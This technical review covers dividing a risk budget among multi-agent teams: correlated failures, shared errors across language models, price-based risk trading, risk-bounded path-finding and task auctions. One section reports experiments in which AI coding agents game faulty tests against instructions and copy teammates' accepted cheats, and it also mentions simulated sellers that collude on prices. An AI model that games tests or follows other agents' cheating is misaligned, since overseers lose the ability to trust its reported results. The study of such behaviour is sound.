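Li measured how far the actual failure rate fell below the limit in a chain of two AI classifiers, one that sorts network traffic and one that identifies the type of attack. Each classifier gives a set of possible answers and fails if the right one is missing. With a 10 percent limit on the chance that either fails, the chain failed in 7.3 percent of cases on average.

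A planner can recover some of the slack by measuring how often agents fail together. For two agents the correction is exact:

P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂).

For ten agents, the valid method is to join them in a tree, a network with no loops, and subtract only the overlaps along its links from the sum of their risks. If each agent has a 1 percent risk and they always fail together, each overlap is also 1 percent. A tree of ten agents has nine links, so the result is 10 − 9 = 1 percent, which is the true risk. Li shows that subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a figure below the true risk. In this example there are 45 pairs, so the result would be 10 − 45 = −35 percent.

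Measuring these overlaps takes a lot of data. When Li audited the whole chain with a large enough sample, the bound on its failures was 13.7 percent tighter than the union bound, but with too small a sample it was looser. A method that combined separate guarantees for the two classifiers with an estimate of their overlap tightened the bound by only 0.6 percent.

All these bounds also need correct failure probabilities for each agent. When Li applied trained classifiers to traffic from a different dataset, the classifiers' sets of possible answers never contained the right one, even where a classifier's single best guess was right 78 percent of the time. Adding up failure probabilities from the old data would have used the wrong inputs, even though the calculation itself was valid.

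Some controllers also use up their failure allowance to save energy. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulate a delivery robot that must reach its target safely at least 60 percent of the time. The standard controller sometimes abandons the delivery because failing uses less energy. Its successful trips have an average cost of 21.8, compared with 19.7 for a controller that minimises the cost of safe trips only. The simulation involved a single robot, but any agent in a team could use its budget the same way.

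### Limiting how many agents fail at once

In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a storm or a software fault, makes several agents fail together. Such failures can make a team look safer if the planner considers only the chance that at least one agent fails. The table compares three teams of ten agents, in which each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing.

| | At most one can fail | Independent | All fail together |
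|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failure | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0 | About 2 in 100 million | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average number in the worst 1% of missions | 1 | 1.4 | 10 |

The common-cause team is the least likely to have any failure but by far the most likely to lose half its members. All three teams meet a 10 percent limit on team failure, so the limit would not help a planner who is worried about losing several agents at once.

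A rare shared fault can greatly increase the chance that many agents fail together. Suppose a fault in shared software disables all ten agents in 0.1 percent of missions, and the rest of each agent's 1 percent risk is independent. The chance that at least one agent fails drops slightly, from 9.6 to 8.7 percent, but the chance that five or more fail rises about 40,000-fold, to 0.1 percent. A planner would have to run about 700 missions to have an even chance of seeing the fault at least once.

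Positive dependence between failures thus helps a team that needs every member and harms a team that relies on backups. Li proves, as do Bhardwaj and colleagues, that for two agents with fixed failure rates, it lowers the chance that at least one fails and raises the chance that both do. In the inspection example, sending a second robot raised the chance of finishing the most dangerous job from 95 to 99.75 percent. The chance would stay at 95 percent if the same flood would stop both robots.

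One remedy is to limit the number of agents lost. Each mission with k or more failures adds at least k to the count of failures, which gives

P(k or more failures) ≤ (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/k

under any dependence. For ten agents at 1 percent, the chance of losing five or more is at most 2 percent. That worst case occurs if there is a 2 percent chance that five randomly chosen agents fail together. To guarantee that the chance of losing five is at most 0.1 percent, the planner would have to cut each budget to 0.05 percent, unless something is known about the causes of failure.

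A limit on the chance of losing five treats a loss of five and a loss of ten alike. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the size of the loss into account. It is the average loss over a chosen fraction α of the worst outcomes, as in the last row of the table. If N is the number of agents lost,

CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(N − t, 0)]/α,

where E stands for the average. For the independent team with α at 1 percent, the best threshold is t = 1. The average number of failures beyond the first is 0.0044, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.44, so the CVaR is 1.44. A CVaR limit of 2 would accept this team and reject the one whose members all fail together.

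Planners can divide a CVaR limit into budgets too. The average number of agents lost in the worst 1 percent of missions is never more than 100 times the average over all missions, which is the sum of the agents' failure probabilities. Budgets that add up to 2 percent therefore keep the CVaR at or below 2 agents, however the failures depend on one another. For ten agents, that means 0.2 percent each, a fifth of what the 10 percent team failure limit allows. Larger budgets require evidence about the worst missions, which is scarce. Only ten of 1,000 simulated missions fall in the worst 1 percent, and a simulation will not include a common cause of failure that its designers overlooked.

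### Shared errors in AI models

It is a poor starting assumption that AI agents on a team fail independently. In an experiment with 18,000 missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues had one language model agent hand its work to another and scored both by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90.0 percent of the missions in which at least one failed. Poor handoffs could explain some of this, but the link between their failures weakened significantly when a different model took the second position, which suggests that the copies also shared weaknesses. Choosing the two different models from different companies had no clear further effect.

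Li found no such effect of sharing a model. In the network traffic task, the remaining dependence arose because some inputs were hard for every model, so using different models would not have removed it.

The importance of a given correlation depends on how reliable the agents are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two agents both fail:

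P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. If both rates are 30 percent and ρ is 0.3, the chance is 15.3 percent, or 1.7 times the figure for independent agents. If both rates are 1 percent, the same correlation gives 0.31 percent, which is 31 times the independent figure. Correlation therefore matters most for the reliable agents that people are most likely to trust with dangerous work.

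Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models and five datasets. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 percent). With another method, the share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9 against 8.4 percent). Differences in accuracy outweighed the benefit of mixing families.

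Larger groups also fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but item difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the accuracy gap between the panel and an independent one.

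In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. But Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more agents all fail. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and every pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent agents would. All three could fail together one time in eight, as they would if fully independent, or one time in four, if exactly one fails the rest of the time.

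Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

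Choosing models that differ from each other reduces errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how differently two models write by compressing their answers together and seeing how much space this saves. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. These studies mostly count wrong answers to test questions, which are much more common than serious accidents. They give good reason to doubt that models fail independently, but they can't tell us how correlated rare failures are in the field.

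### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because one copies another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted breaking these rules to pass the faulty test as cheating, and agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time.

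In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, automatically labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. To isolate the cause, Vaid also planted records that differed in a single feature. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for the main model and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

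Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labeled "accepted."

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but to only 12 percent when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 percent of the time otherwise. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread may depend heavily on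 the task.

Copying can push agents over their individual budgets without raising the chance that at least one agent cheats. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of cheating unprompted, and each of the others copies the first agent to cheat with probability 0.94. Copying can't begin until someone has cheated, so the chance of at least one agent cheating stays at 9.6 percent, within a 10 percent team limit. But each agent's own chance of cheating rises to about 9 percent, far over its 1 percent budget, and the average number of agents that cheat rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

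Team conditions can also break the team limit by making the first cheat more likely. In Vaid's live teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Further tests traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. A planner who had tested each agent alone and found a 7 percent risk would expect at most a 28 percent chance of any cheating in a team of four. At 33 percent each, the chance is about 80 percent if the agents are independent. The individual probabilities in the union bound must therefore come from tests under team conditions.

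Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

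A group can fail without any one agent failing. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated sellers can come to keep prices high without any instruction to collude, and that safeguards on individual agents do not prevent such outcomes. The union bound covers only the failures that a planner has assigned to some agent's budget. To control prices in such a market, the planner would need a separate limit on price.

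## Setting a price on risk so that agents can trade it

Equal risk budgets keep a team within its failure limit, but they can give risk to agents that gain little from it. Ono and Williams illustrate this with two uncrewed aircraft fighting a forest fire: a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft that watches the fire with sensors. The mission fails if either aircraft is lost, and the chance of that must be at most 0.1 percent. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, where a crash is more likely, but the tanker gains much more from flying low.

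In *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, Ono and Williams (2009) simulated this mission with a height penalty 100 times larger for the tanker than for the reconnaissance aircraft. The best plan gave the tanker 99.2 percent of the permitted risk and the other aircraft 0.8 percent. An equal split would have kept the tanker higher so that the reconnaissance aircraft could take slightly better pictures.

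The same reasoning applies within a single agent's plan. In another of their examples, a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of crashing stays in the middle of the track on the straight and passes close to the wall at the corner, where the same risk saves more time. Likewise, the tanker took 99.9 percent of its share of the risk directly above the fire.

*Iterative risk allocation* is a method for finding such plans. It starts by dividing the risk limit equally among all the points where the car could hit a wall, and plans the fastest route under those limits. It then takes risk from points where the route leaves some unused, gives it to points where the limit is slowing the car down, and plans again. The new plan is never worse than the old one, because the old route still satisfies the new limits. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014)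 traces the underlying mathematics to Prékopa in 1999, and the idea of risk allocation to Ono and Williams in 2008.

A central planner could do the same for a whole team, but it would have to plan for every agent at once. Ono and Williams's market-based version, MIRA, lets each agent make its own plan.

### How a price replaces the central planner

Let Jᵢ(Δᵢ) be the lowest cost at which agent i can do its work with an exposure budget of Δᵢ. A larger budget never raises this cost. By the union bound, the team stays within its failure limit S if the budgets add up to no more than S, so the problem is to

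minimise J₁(Δ₁) + J₂(Δ₂) + … + Jₙ(Δₙ)

subject to Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ S.

Only the limit on the sum connects the agents. Ono and Williams replace it with a Lagrange multiplier, p, which is a penalty on each unit of risk. The team then minimises

J₁(Δ₁) + … + Jₙ(Δₙ) + p(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ − S).

For a given p, the term pS is a constant, and everything else splits into one part for each agent. Agent i can therefore minimise

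Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + pΔᵢ

without knowing anything about the others. A buyer who pays p for each unit of risk would face the same problem, so p is the price of risk. The amount that the agent chooses is its demand, Dᵢ(p). If the cost curve is smooth, the agent keeps adding risk until one more unit would save exactly p:

−Jᵢ′(Δᵢ) = p.

Every agent faces the same price, so a little more risk is worth the same to each of them. If it were worth more to one agent than to another, moving some risk from the second to the first would lower the total cost.

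The price must also satisfy

p(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ − S) = 0.

If the price is positive, total demand for risk must equal the limit. If total demand is within the limit even when risk is free, the right price is zero. If demand exceeds the limit at every price, even the agents' safest plans together carry too much risk, and no division of the limit will work.

If the agents' total demand for risk at price p equals the limit S, the resulting plan is the best one. Each agent has minimised its own cost plus payment, so no other plan can have a lower sum of costs and payments. The payments add up to pS in this plan and to at most pS in any other that meets the limit, so no other such plan can have lower costs. The payments are used only in the calculation and aren't part of the team's cost.

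### An example with two agents

Suppose the first agent's cost is 4/d₁ and the second's is 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their risk budgets in percent. The team limit is 0.3 percent. At price p, the first agent minimises 4/d₁ + pd₁, which gives d₁ = 2/√p. The same calculation for the second agent gives d₂ = 1/√p.

| Price | First agent's demand | Second agent's demand | Total demand (limit 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
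| 25 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 400 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

At a price of 100, demand for risk equals the limit. The agents' costs are 20 and 10, for a total of 30. With equal risk budgets of 0.15 percent, the costs would be 26.7 and 6.7, for a total of 33.3, or 11 percent more.

The amount saved depends on how much the agents differ. If both had the same cost curve, the equal split would be the best. If the first agent's cost were 100/d₁ instead of 4/d₁, the equal split would cost 67 percent more than the best one.

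The operator can also use the price to estimate what a looser limit would be worth. Raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.31 percent reduces the minimum total cost from 30 to 29.03. This saving of 0.97 is close to the estimate of 1, which is the price of 100 multiplied by the extra 0.01.

Li proves that, among budgets with a fixed sum, equal ones give the highest guaranteed chance that every step of a chain succeeds, when the guarantee is the product of the steps' success rates. For example, budgets of 5 and 5 percent guarantee a 90.25 percent chance of success, while 9 and 1 percent guarantee 90.09 percent. The equal split also had the highest success rate of the three Li tested on a chain of two classifiers. But the difference in the guarantee is tiny when risks are small, and the guarantee doesn't account for the cost of the work. Li adds that giving more of the budget to a much harder step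 could improve actual performance, even though it weakens the guarantee.

### Finding the right price

In MIRA, a central program first announces a price for risk. Each agent replies with its demand, and the program raises the price if total demand is above the limit or lowers it if demand is below. Economists call this tâtonnement. Agents send only their demands, so they don't have to reveal their costs or plans.

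The simplest rule changes the price in proportion to the excess demand:

new price = old price + λ × (total demand − S),

with zero as the minimum. The difficulty lies in choosing λ. In the example, starting from a price of 25 with λ = 100, it takes more than 20 rounds to get within 1 of the right price. With λ = 2,000, the price overshoots and keeps swinging from one side of 100 to the other. The safe range depends on the agents' demand curves, which the central program doesn't know in advance.

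Ono and Williams instead use root-finding to get the price at which total demand minus the limit equals zero. A planner can start with one price that is too low and another that is too high, test the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the answer. Starting from 25 and 400, this gets within 1 of the right price in eight rounds. They use Brent's method, which is usually faster. It fits a line or a curve through recent results to estimate the root, and goes back to halving the interval when the estimate is poor. Brent's method needs neither λ nor the slope of the demand curve. They suggest that nobody had used it for tâtonnement before because real markets don't adjust prices in such a complicated way, but this doesn't matter when the only goal is to find the best plan.

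Brent's method requires total demand to be continuous, meaning that it does not jump as the price changes. If continuous demand is above the limit at one price and below it at another, it must equal the limit at some price in between.

Ono (2012), in *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk*, proves that demand is continuous if the agents' movements follow linear equations with normally distributed disturbances, the team limit is below 50 percent, and the cost function and permitted region are both convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

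The proof depends on mixing plans. Suppose a vehicle has one best plan for a risk budget of 0.1 percent and another for 0.2 percent. Under these conditions, the plan halfway between them is safe enough for a budget of 0.15 percent and costs no more than their average. It also has some safety margin to spare, which the vehicle can use to lower its cost further. Therefore, wherever extra risk still helps, each unit saves strictly less than the one before, and a small change in price causes only a small change in demand.

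Ono and Williams timed three methods on planning problems with random constraints and averaged the results over ten runs. The times are in seconds, exclude communication delays, and assume that the agents calculate in parallel.

| Method | Two agents | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| Central planner | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Prices with proportional steps | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |

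With eight agents, MIRA was more than eight times as fast as the central planner. The proportional rule was slower than central planning at every size, so MIRA's speed came from how it searches for the price, not just from dividing up the work.

Later tests were less favourable for small teams. Ono averaged 100 runs for each of several team sizes from 2 to 128 agents, and found that MIRA was slower than the central planner for teams of fewer than eight. It was faster for teams larger than eight, and the gap grew quickly. Ono's fitted curves put the time for 16 agents at about 20 seconds with MIRA and nearly 170 with the central planner. MIRA took about 40 rounds whatever the team size, but it still slowed down as teams grew because each round has to wait for the slowest agent.

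In the fire-fighting example, MIRA's total cost was within 0.01 percent of the central planner's. Williams and Ono report that the central program typically uses less than 0.1 percent of the computing time. The program is still a single point of failure, though each agent could run its own copy. The agents must wait for the final price before acting, because their demands at an earlier price may exceed the limit.

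If a team has several risk limits, such as one on crashes and another on late arrivals, each needs its own price. Changing one price can alter the demand for the other kind of risk. Brent's method no longer applies because it can search for only one number. The methods that replace it generally need stronger conditions to guarantee an answer.

MIRA also relies on honest replies. If the first agent in the example acted as though its cost were 16/d₁, it would receive 0.24 percent of the risk and the second agent 0.06 percent. The first agent's true cost would fall from 20 to 16.7, but the team's would rise from 30 to 33.3, the same as with equal budgets. Such exaggeration is unlikely to matter when one operator programs all the agents. It could matter if the agents belong to different companies and the payments are imaginary, since exaggerating would then cost nothing.

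### When no price balances demand

Many choices in task allocation are discrete. A robot either does a job or leaves it, and takes either the short road or the long one, so its demand for risk jumps at certain prices.

Suppose robots A and B can each take a safe road with no risk or a dangerous shortcut. The shortcut saves A 6 units of cost at a risk of 0.3 percent, and saves B 3 units at a risk of 0.2 percent. A will take its shortcut if the price of risk is below 20 per percentage point, and B will if it is below 15. With a team limit of 0.2 percent, the best plan is to send only B by the shortcut, but no price produces this plan. At any price low enough for B to take its shortcut, A takes its shortcut too, which brings the total risk to 0.5 percent. Above 20, both robots take the safe road and the team saves nothing.

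A rule that keeps raising and lowering the price would keep crossing 20 without settling. A safer rule stops at the lowest price that keeps demand within the limit, which leaves some of the limit unused. If the robots' demands jump at different prices, the unused part is smaller than the largest single jump. The unused part matters little for a hundred robots with small shortcuts, but in the example the entire limit goes unused.

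Obstacles cause the same problem even when a vehicle can move freely. The halfway point between a route to the left of a pillar and a route to the right may be inside the pillar, so the mixing argument fails. In one of Ono's simulations, a single vehicle can cross a room through a narrow gap or take a detour. With a permitted collision risk of 10 percent, it uses the gap at a cost of 1.21. With 1 percent it takes the detour at a cost of 3.64, and with 0.1 percent it takes a wider detour at 3.84. If these were the only options, the vehicle would choose 10 percent at any price below about 0.27 per percentage point and 0.1 percent at any higher price. It would never choose 1 percent, so a planner using prices could not find the 1 percent plan even if it were the best one for the team.

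Dynamic programming avoids this difficulty by building a table. For each possible amount of total risk, the planner records the lowest cost for the first agent, then for the first two, and so on. With robots A and B, the plan recorded for 0.2 percent correctly sends only B by the shortcut. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses dynamic programming to divide a risk budget among AI agents that work in sequence. It aims to choose the combination of agents with the lowest value at risk, the loss that the system will exceed with no more than a stated probability. The drawback of dynamic programming is that the planner must know each agent's options, whereas a market needs only each agent's demand for risk.

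### Sharing a risk budget while finding paths

Parimi and Williams adapt risk trading to a problem full of such jumps. Several robots navigate by camera images and must reach their destinations without colliding. A learning system turns the images into a network of waypoints and estimates the length and risk of each link. Earlier planners deleted every link whose risk was above a threshold, which could make a destination unreachable even when the team could accept the risk. Parimi and Williams keep the risky links and give the team one shared risk budget.

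The planner builds on conflict-based search, which plans each robot's path separately and then checks for collisions. When two paths collide, the search tries replanning one robot's path to avoid the collision, then tries replanning the other's instead. The planner also gives each robot a risk budget, initially an equal share of the total, and looks for the robot's shortest path within that budget. If it can't find one, it reallocates the risk among the robots.

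The simpler of their two schemes, EQUIRIS, transfers surplus risk. It calculates the least risk each robot must take to reach its destination. The planner then uses the surplus from robots that have more than this minimum to bring the failing robots up to theirs. If the surplus is too small, the planner abandons that branch of the search.

Suppose three robots have 4 units each and their minimum needs are 7, 2 and 1. The first robot is 3 units short, while the second can spare 2 and the third can spare 3. EQUIRIS takes surpluses in a fixed order, so it takes 2 units from the second robot and 1 from the third. The second robot must now use its safest path, which may be very long. Taking all 3 units from the third robot might have been better for the team, but EQUIRIS doesn't compare path lengths.

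WALRIS instead sets a price on risk. At each price, a robot tries its current risk budget and two others, one higher and one lower by 5 percent of the team's total. It chooses the path that minimizes length plus price times risk. The planner raises the price if the team's total risk is too high and lowers it otherwise, for up to 20 rounds. It keeps the shortest set of paths that meets the risk limit, so it can return a usable plan even if no price makes the team's total risk equal the limit exactly.

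They tested the schemes on 1,500 problems, 50 for each combination of five environments, two team sizes (five and ten robots) and three levels of difficulty. One environment was a simple two-dimensional map and the other four were realistic indoor scenes. For each problem, they found the risks of the safest and shortest sets of paths, then tried five risk budgets spaced evenly between those two values. A run succeeded if the robots avoided collisions and stayed within the risk budget.

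At the tightest budget, which only just allowed the team's safest paths, EQUIRIS succeeded in 74 percent of runs on the two-dimensional map and 76 percent in the indoor scenes. Parimi and Williams describe WALRIS as more robust at this budget but give no figure. Both schemes succeeded in nearly all runs once the budget was slightly looser. With medium and large budgets, WALRIS found shorter paths than EQUIRIS. In one indoor example, the average path under WALRIS fell from 15 steps to 10.5 when the budget moved a quarter of the way from the safest plan towards the shortest plan.

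In a separate test with ten robots on problems chosen to be hard, a version that gave each robot a fixed, equal share of the risk never succeeded at any of the five risk budgets. Three versions that started with different splits but could reallocate risk performed almost identically to one another. At least on these problems, the ability to move risk between robots therefore mattered much more than the starting split.

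Risk in these experiments is a penalty for being close to obstacles, not a probability. Each step a robot takes at the edge of an obstacle adds a penalty of 2, which falls steadily to 0 at a set distance away. The planner sums a learned estimate of this penalty along each path, and in one example a competing method had a total of 20.2. Because the penalties can simply be added, the planner doesn't need the union bound to combine them. But a limit on the total doesn't limit the chance of a collision. Parimi and Williams acknowledge that errors in the learned estimates would distort the budget, and that a stronger guarantee would require checking the estimates against actual failure rates.

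Conflict-based search is complete, meaning that it will eventually find a solution if one exists, but reallocating the risk also removes this guarantee. EQUIRIS tries only one transfer before abandoning a branch, and WALRIS tries only a few nearby budgets at each price, so both can miss a workable plan. An exact method for dividing the risk might restore the guarantee, but it would take longer. The underlying search is already slow in the worst case, and the largest team tested had ten robots.

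### When one agent gets most of the risk

Trading can leave one agent with most of the team's risk. In the fire-fighting simulation, the tanker's chance of failure was 124 times that of the reconnaissance aircraft. MIRA ranks this plan best because it has the lowest total cost, which doesn't depend on which agent bears the risk.

For robots, this may be what the operator wants. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) proposes a rule under which a robot takes more risk whenever the team gains more than the robot loses. The idea comes from inclusive fitness, a biological theory of why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Such a rule is harder to defend if the aircraft have human crews, since a faster mission does not make up for what a crew loses.

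Tightening the total budget doesn't always make plans more balanced, although Parimi and Williams propose it as a remedy and expect it to make plans both more balanced and more cautious. In the example with costs 4/d₁ and 1/d₂, the first agent takes two-thirds of the risk however small the total is. The table shows that an individual cap can protect that agent at a lower cost.

| Arrangement | First agent's risk | Second agent's risk | Total cost |
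|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade, total limit 0.3% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 30.0 |
| Free trade, total limit 0.225% | 0.15% | 0.075% | 40.0 |
| Total limit 0.3%, cap of 0.15% each | 0.15% | 0.15% | 33.3 |
| Total limit 0.3%, cap of 0.18% each | 0.18% | 0.12% | 30.6 |

Tightening the limit on the team's total risk to 0.225 percent protects the first agent as much as capping each agent's risk at 0.15 percent, but the total cost is 6.7 higher. The tighter limit also makes a failure somewhere in the team less likely, so it is the better choice if the team's overall risk is also too high. If the first agent's risk is the only concern, a cap protects it at a lower total cost. A milder cap of 0.18 percent raises the total cost by less than 2 percent.

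A market can also work with caps. An agent that reaches its cap stops buying risk, so its demand still changes without jumps and Brent's method still works. With the cap of 0.15 percent, the price falls from 100 to 44 because the first agent can no longer bid for more risk. A little extra risk would still save that agent about 178 per percentage point, so the team loses roughly 134 (178 − 44) for each percentage point by which the cap restricts the agent.

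The main argument against caps is still that they could make a mission impossible, as in the search and rescue case. Fixed equal budgets failed in the path-finding tests, which shows how serious this can be, but those budgets allowed no trade. Caps set at twice the equal share, for example, would still let one robot take on much more risk than the others.

A team can also pool only some kinds of risk. In Ono's example, two aircraft are landing at the same airport. Each has its own limit of 0.1 percent on the chance of entering a no-fly zone, and they share a limit of 1 percent on the chance that either fails to arrive on time. Neither aircraft can use the other's no-fly allowance, but a delay to one can use up most of the shared allowance for lateness. For this kind of real-time flying, Ono's planner divides the shared risk in proportion to the distance each aircraft still has to travel,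 instead of searching for a price. This is quicker but doesn't necessarily give the best division.

Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, penalize plans that divide risk unevenly but do not forbid them. They measure each agent's risk separately, then apply a second risk measure across the agents. If the second measure is a plain average, risks of 0.20 and 0.10 percent score the same as 0.15 and 0.15 percent. If it is the maximum, the uneven pair scores 0.20 and the even pair 0.15. CVaR, here the average over the agents with the highest risks, falls between the plain average and the maximum. They apply the approach to disaster relief, where a central authority distributes resources and each area manages its own risk. The operator still has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off agent, just as a cap requires someone to choose its level.

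## Task auctions in which each agent bids within a risk allowance

Trading in risk determines how much risk each agent may take on, but not which agent does which task. Robots in the field may have to assign tasks without a central planner, because they are out of contact with the base or because plans have to change too quickly. They can hold an auction in which each robot bids for the tasks it could do well and each task goes to the highest bidder. If the robots calculate their bids under a risk allowance, the auction can also limit the team's shortfall risk, which is its chance of missing a promised total.

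### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which many later auction methods for robots build on. Each robot alternates between building a list of tasks for itself (its bundle) and comparing bids with its neighbours, so the algorithm needs no auctioneer.

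To build its bundle, a robot calculates how much each task would add to its total score, given the tasks already in the bundle. It ignores any task for which it has recorded a higher bid from another robot. From the rest, it adds the task with the largest gain, records that gain as its bid, and repeats until the bundle is full or no task is worth adding. It then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has recorded for each task and who made it. A robot that receives word of a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost task. It then starts adding tasks again.

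Suppose robots A and B are bidding for three tasks. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 are worth 10, 8 and 5 points to A, and 9, 3 and 7 points to B, minus 2 points for each task already on the robot's list, because the robot will get to the new task later. A lists all three tasks, with bids of 10, 6 and 1. B lists task 1 with a bid of 9 and then task 3 with a bid of 5. When they compare bids, B loses task 1 and has to drop task 3 as well. B then lists task 3 again, this time first, with a bid of 7, and A gives that task up. A ends with tasks 1 and 2 and B with task 3, for a total of 23 points, which is the highest possible.

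If a task never adds more to a robot's score when the robot's task list is longer, the process ends with no two robots holding the same task. The total score is then at least half of the best possible, a guarantee that *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites. The total can be close to half. Suppose each robot can do only one task, robot A would score 11 on task 1 and 10 on task 2, and robot B would score 10 on task 1 and nothing on task 2. A wins task 1 and the team scores 11, although giving task 2 to A and task 1 to B would score 20.

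An exposure cap is easy to add, since a robot can skip any task that would take it over its risk allowance. But the algorithm is greedy, so it can leave a last dangerous task unassigned because no robot has enough allowance left to take it.

The auction also requires many messages. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, call this a core limitation in large teams and on slow networks. In their version, robots negotiate only after a significant event, such as a failed action or the discovery of an urgent target. In simulations, this version completed about as many tasks as methods that communicate heavily, often with about a tenth of the network traffic.

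Unreliable messages are a more serious problem. Lott and Honary (2026) compared six methods on 500 sets of ten targets under 25 communication conditions in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. An asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm was one of three methods that became unstable or unviable as communication got worse, while two others worked under every condition. Lost messages can also change which agents face danger. If agent A never learns that agent B has outbid it, both may go to the same hazardous site, exposing the team to that risk twice.

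### Bidding at a low percentile

Ponda and colleagues adapted the bundle algorithm to a team of uncrewed aircraft with urgent tasks. The reward for a task shrinks exponentially if the aircraft finishes late, and falls to zero after a deadline. Aircraft speeds and task durations are uncertain. One slow task delays all the later ones, so there is usually no formula for the distribution of an aircraft's total score.

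Each agent therefore estimates the distribution by sampling. It draws, say, 1,000 possible combinations of speeds and durations and calculates its score in each. If its risk allowance is 5 percent, it promises the 50th lowest score, because it should do at least that well about 95 percent of the time.

In *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, 2012), each agent calculates this low-percentile score for its whole schedule with and without the new task, then bids the difference. The bid therefore includes any harm the new task does to tasks already in the schedule. Uncertain scores can break the rule that tasks add less to longer schedules, so Ponda also caps each bid at the agent's lowest earlier bid.

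The size of the allowance can change which task an agent prefers. Suppose one task always pays 60, and another has an 80 percent chance of paying 100 and a 20 percent chance of paying nothing. An agent that bids the average payoff would offer 60 for the first and 80 for the second. With a 10 percent allowance, it would offer 60 and 0, because the second task's 20 percent chance of paying nothing exceeds the allowance. With a 25 percent allowance, it would offer 60 and 100, because that chance falls within the allowance and the agent can ignore it.

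### From the team's limit to each agent's allowance

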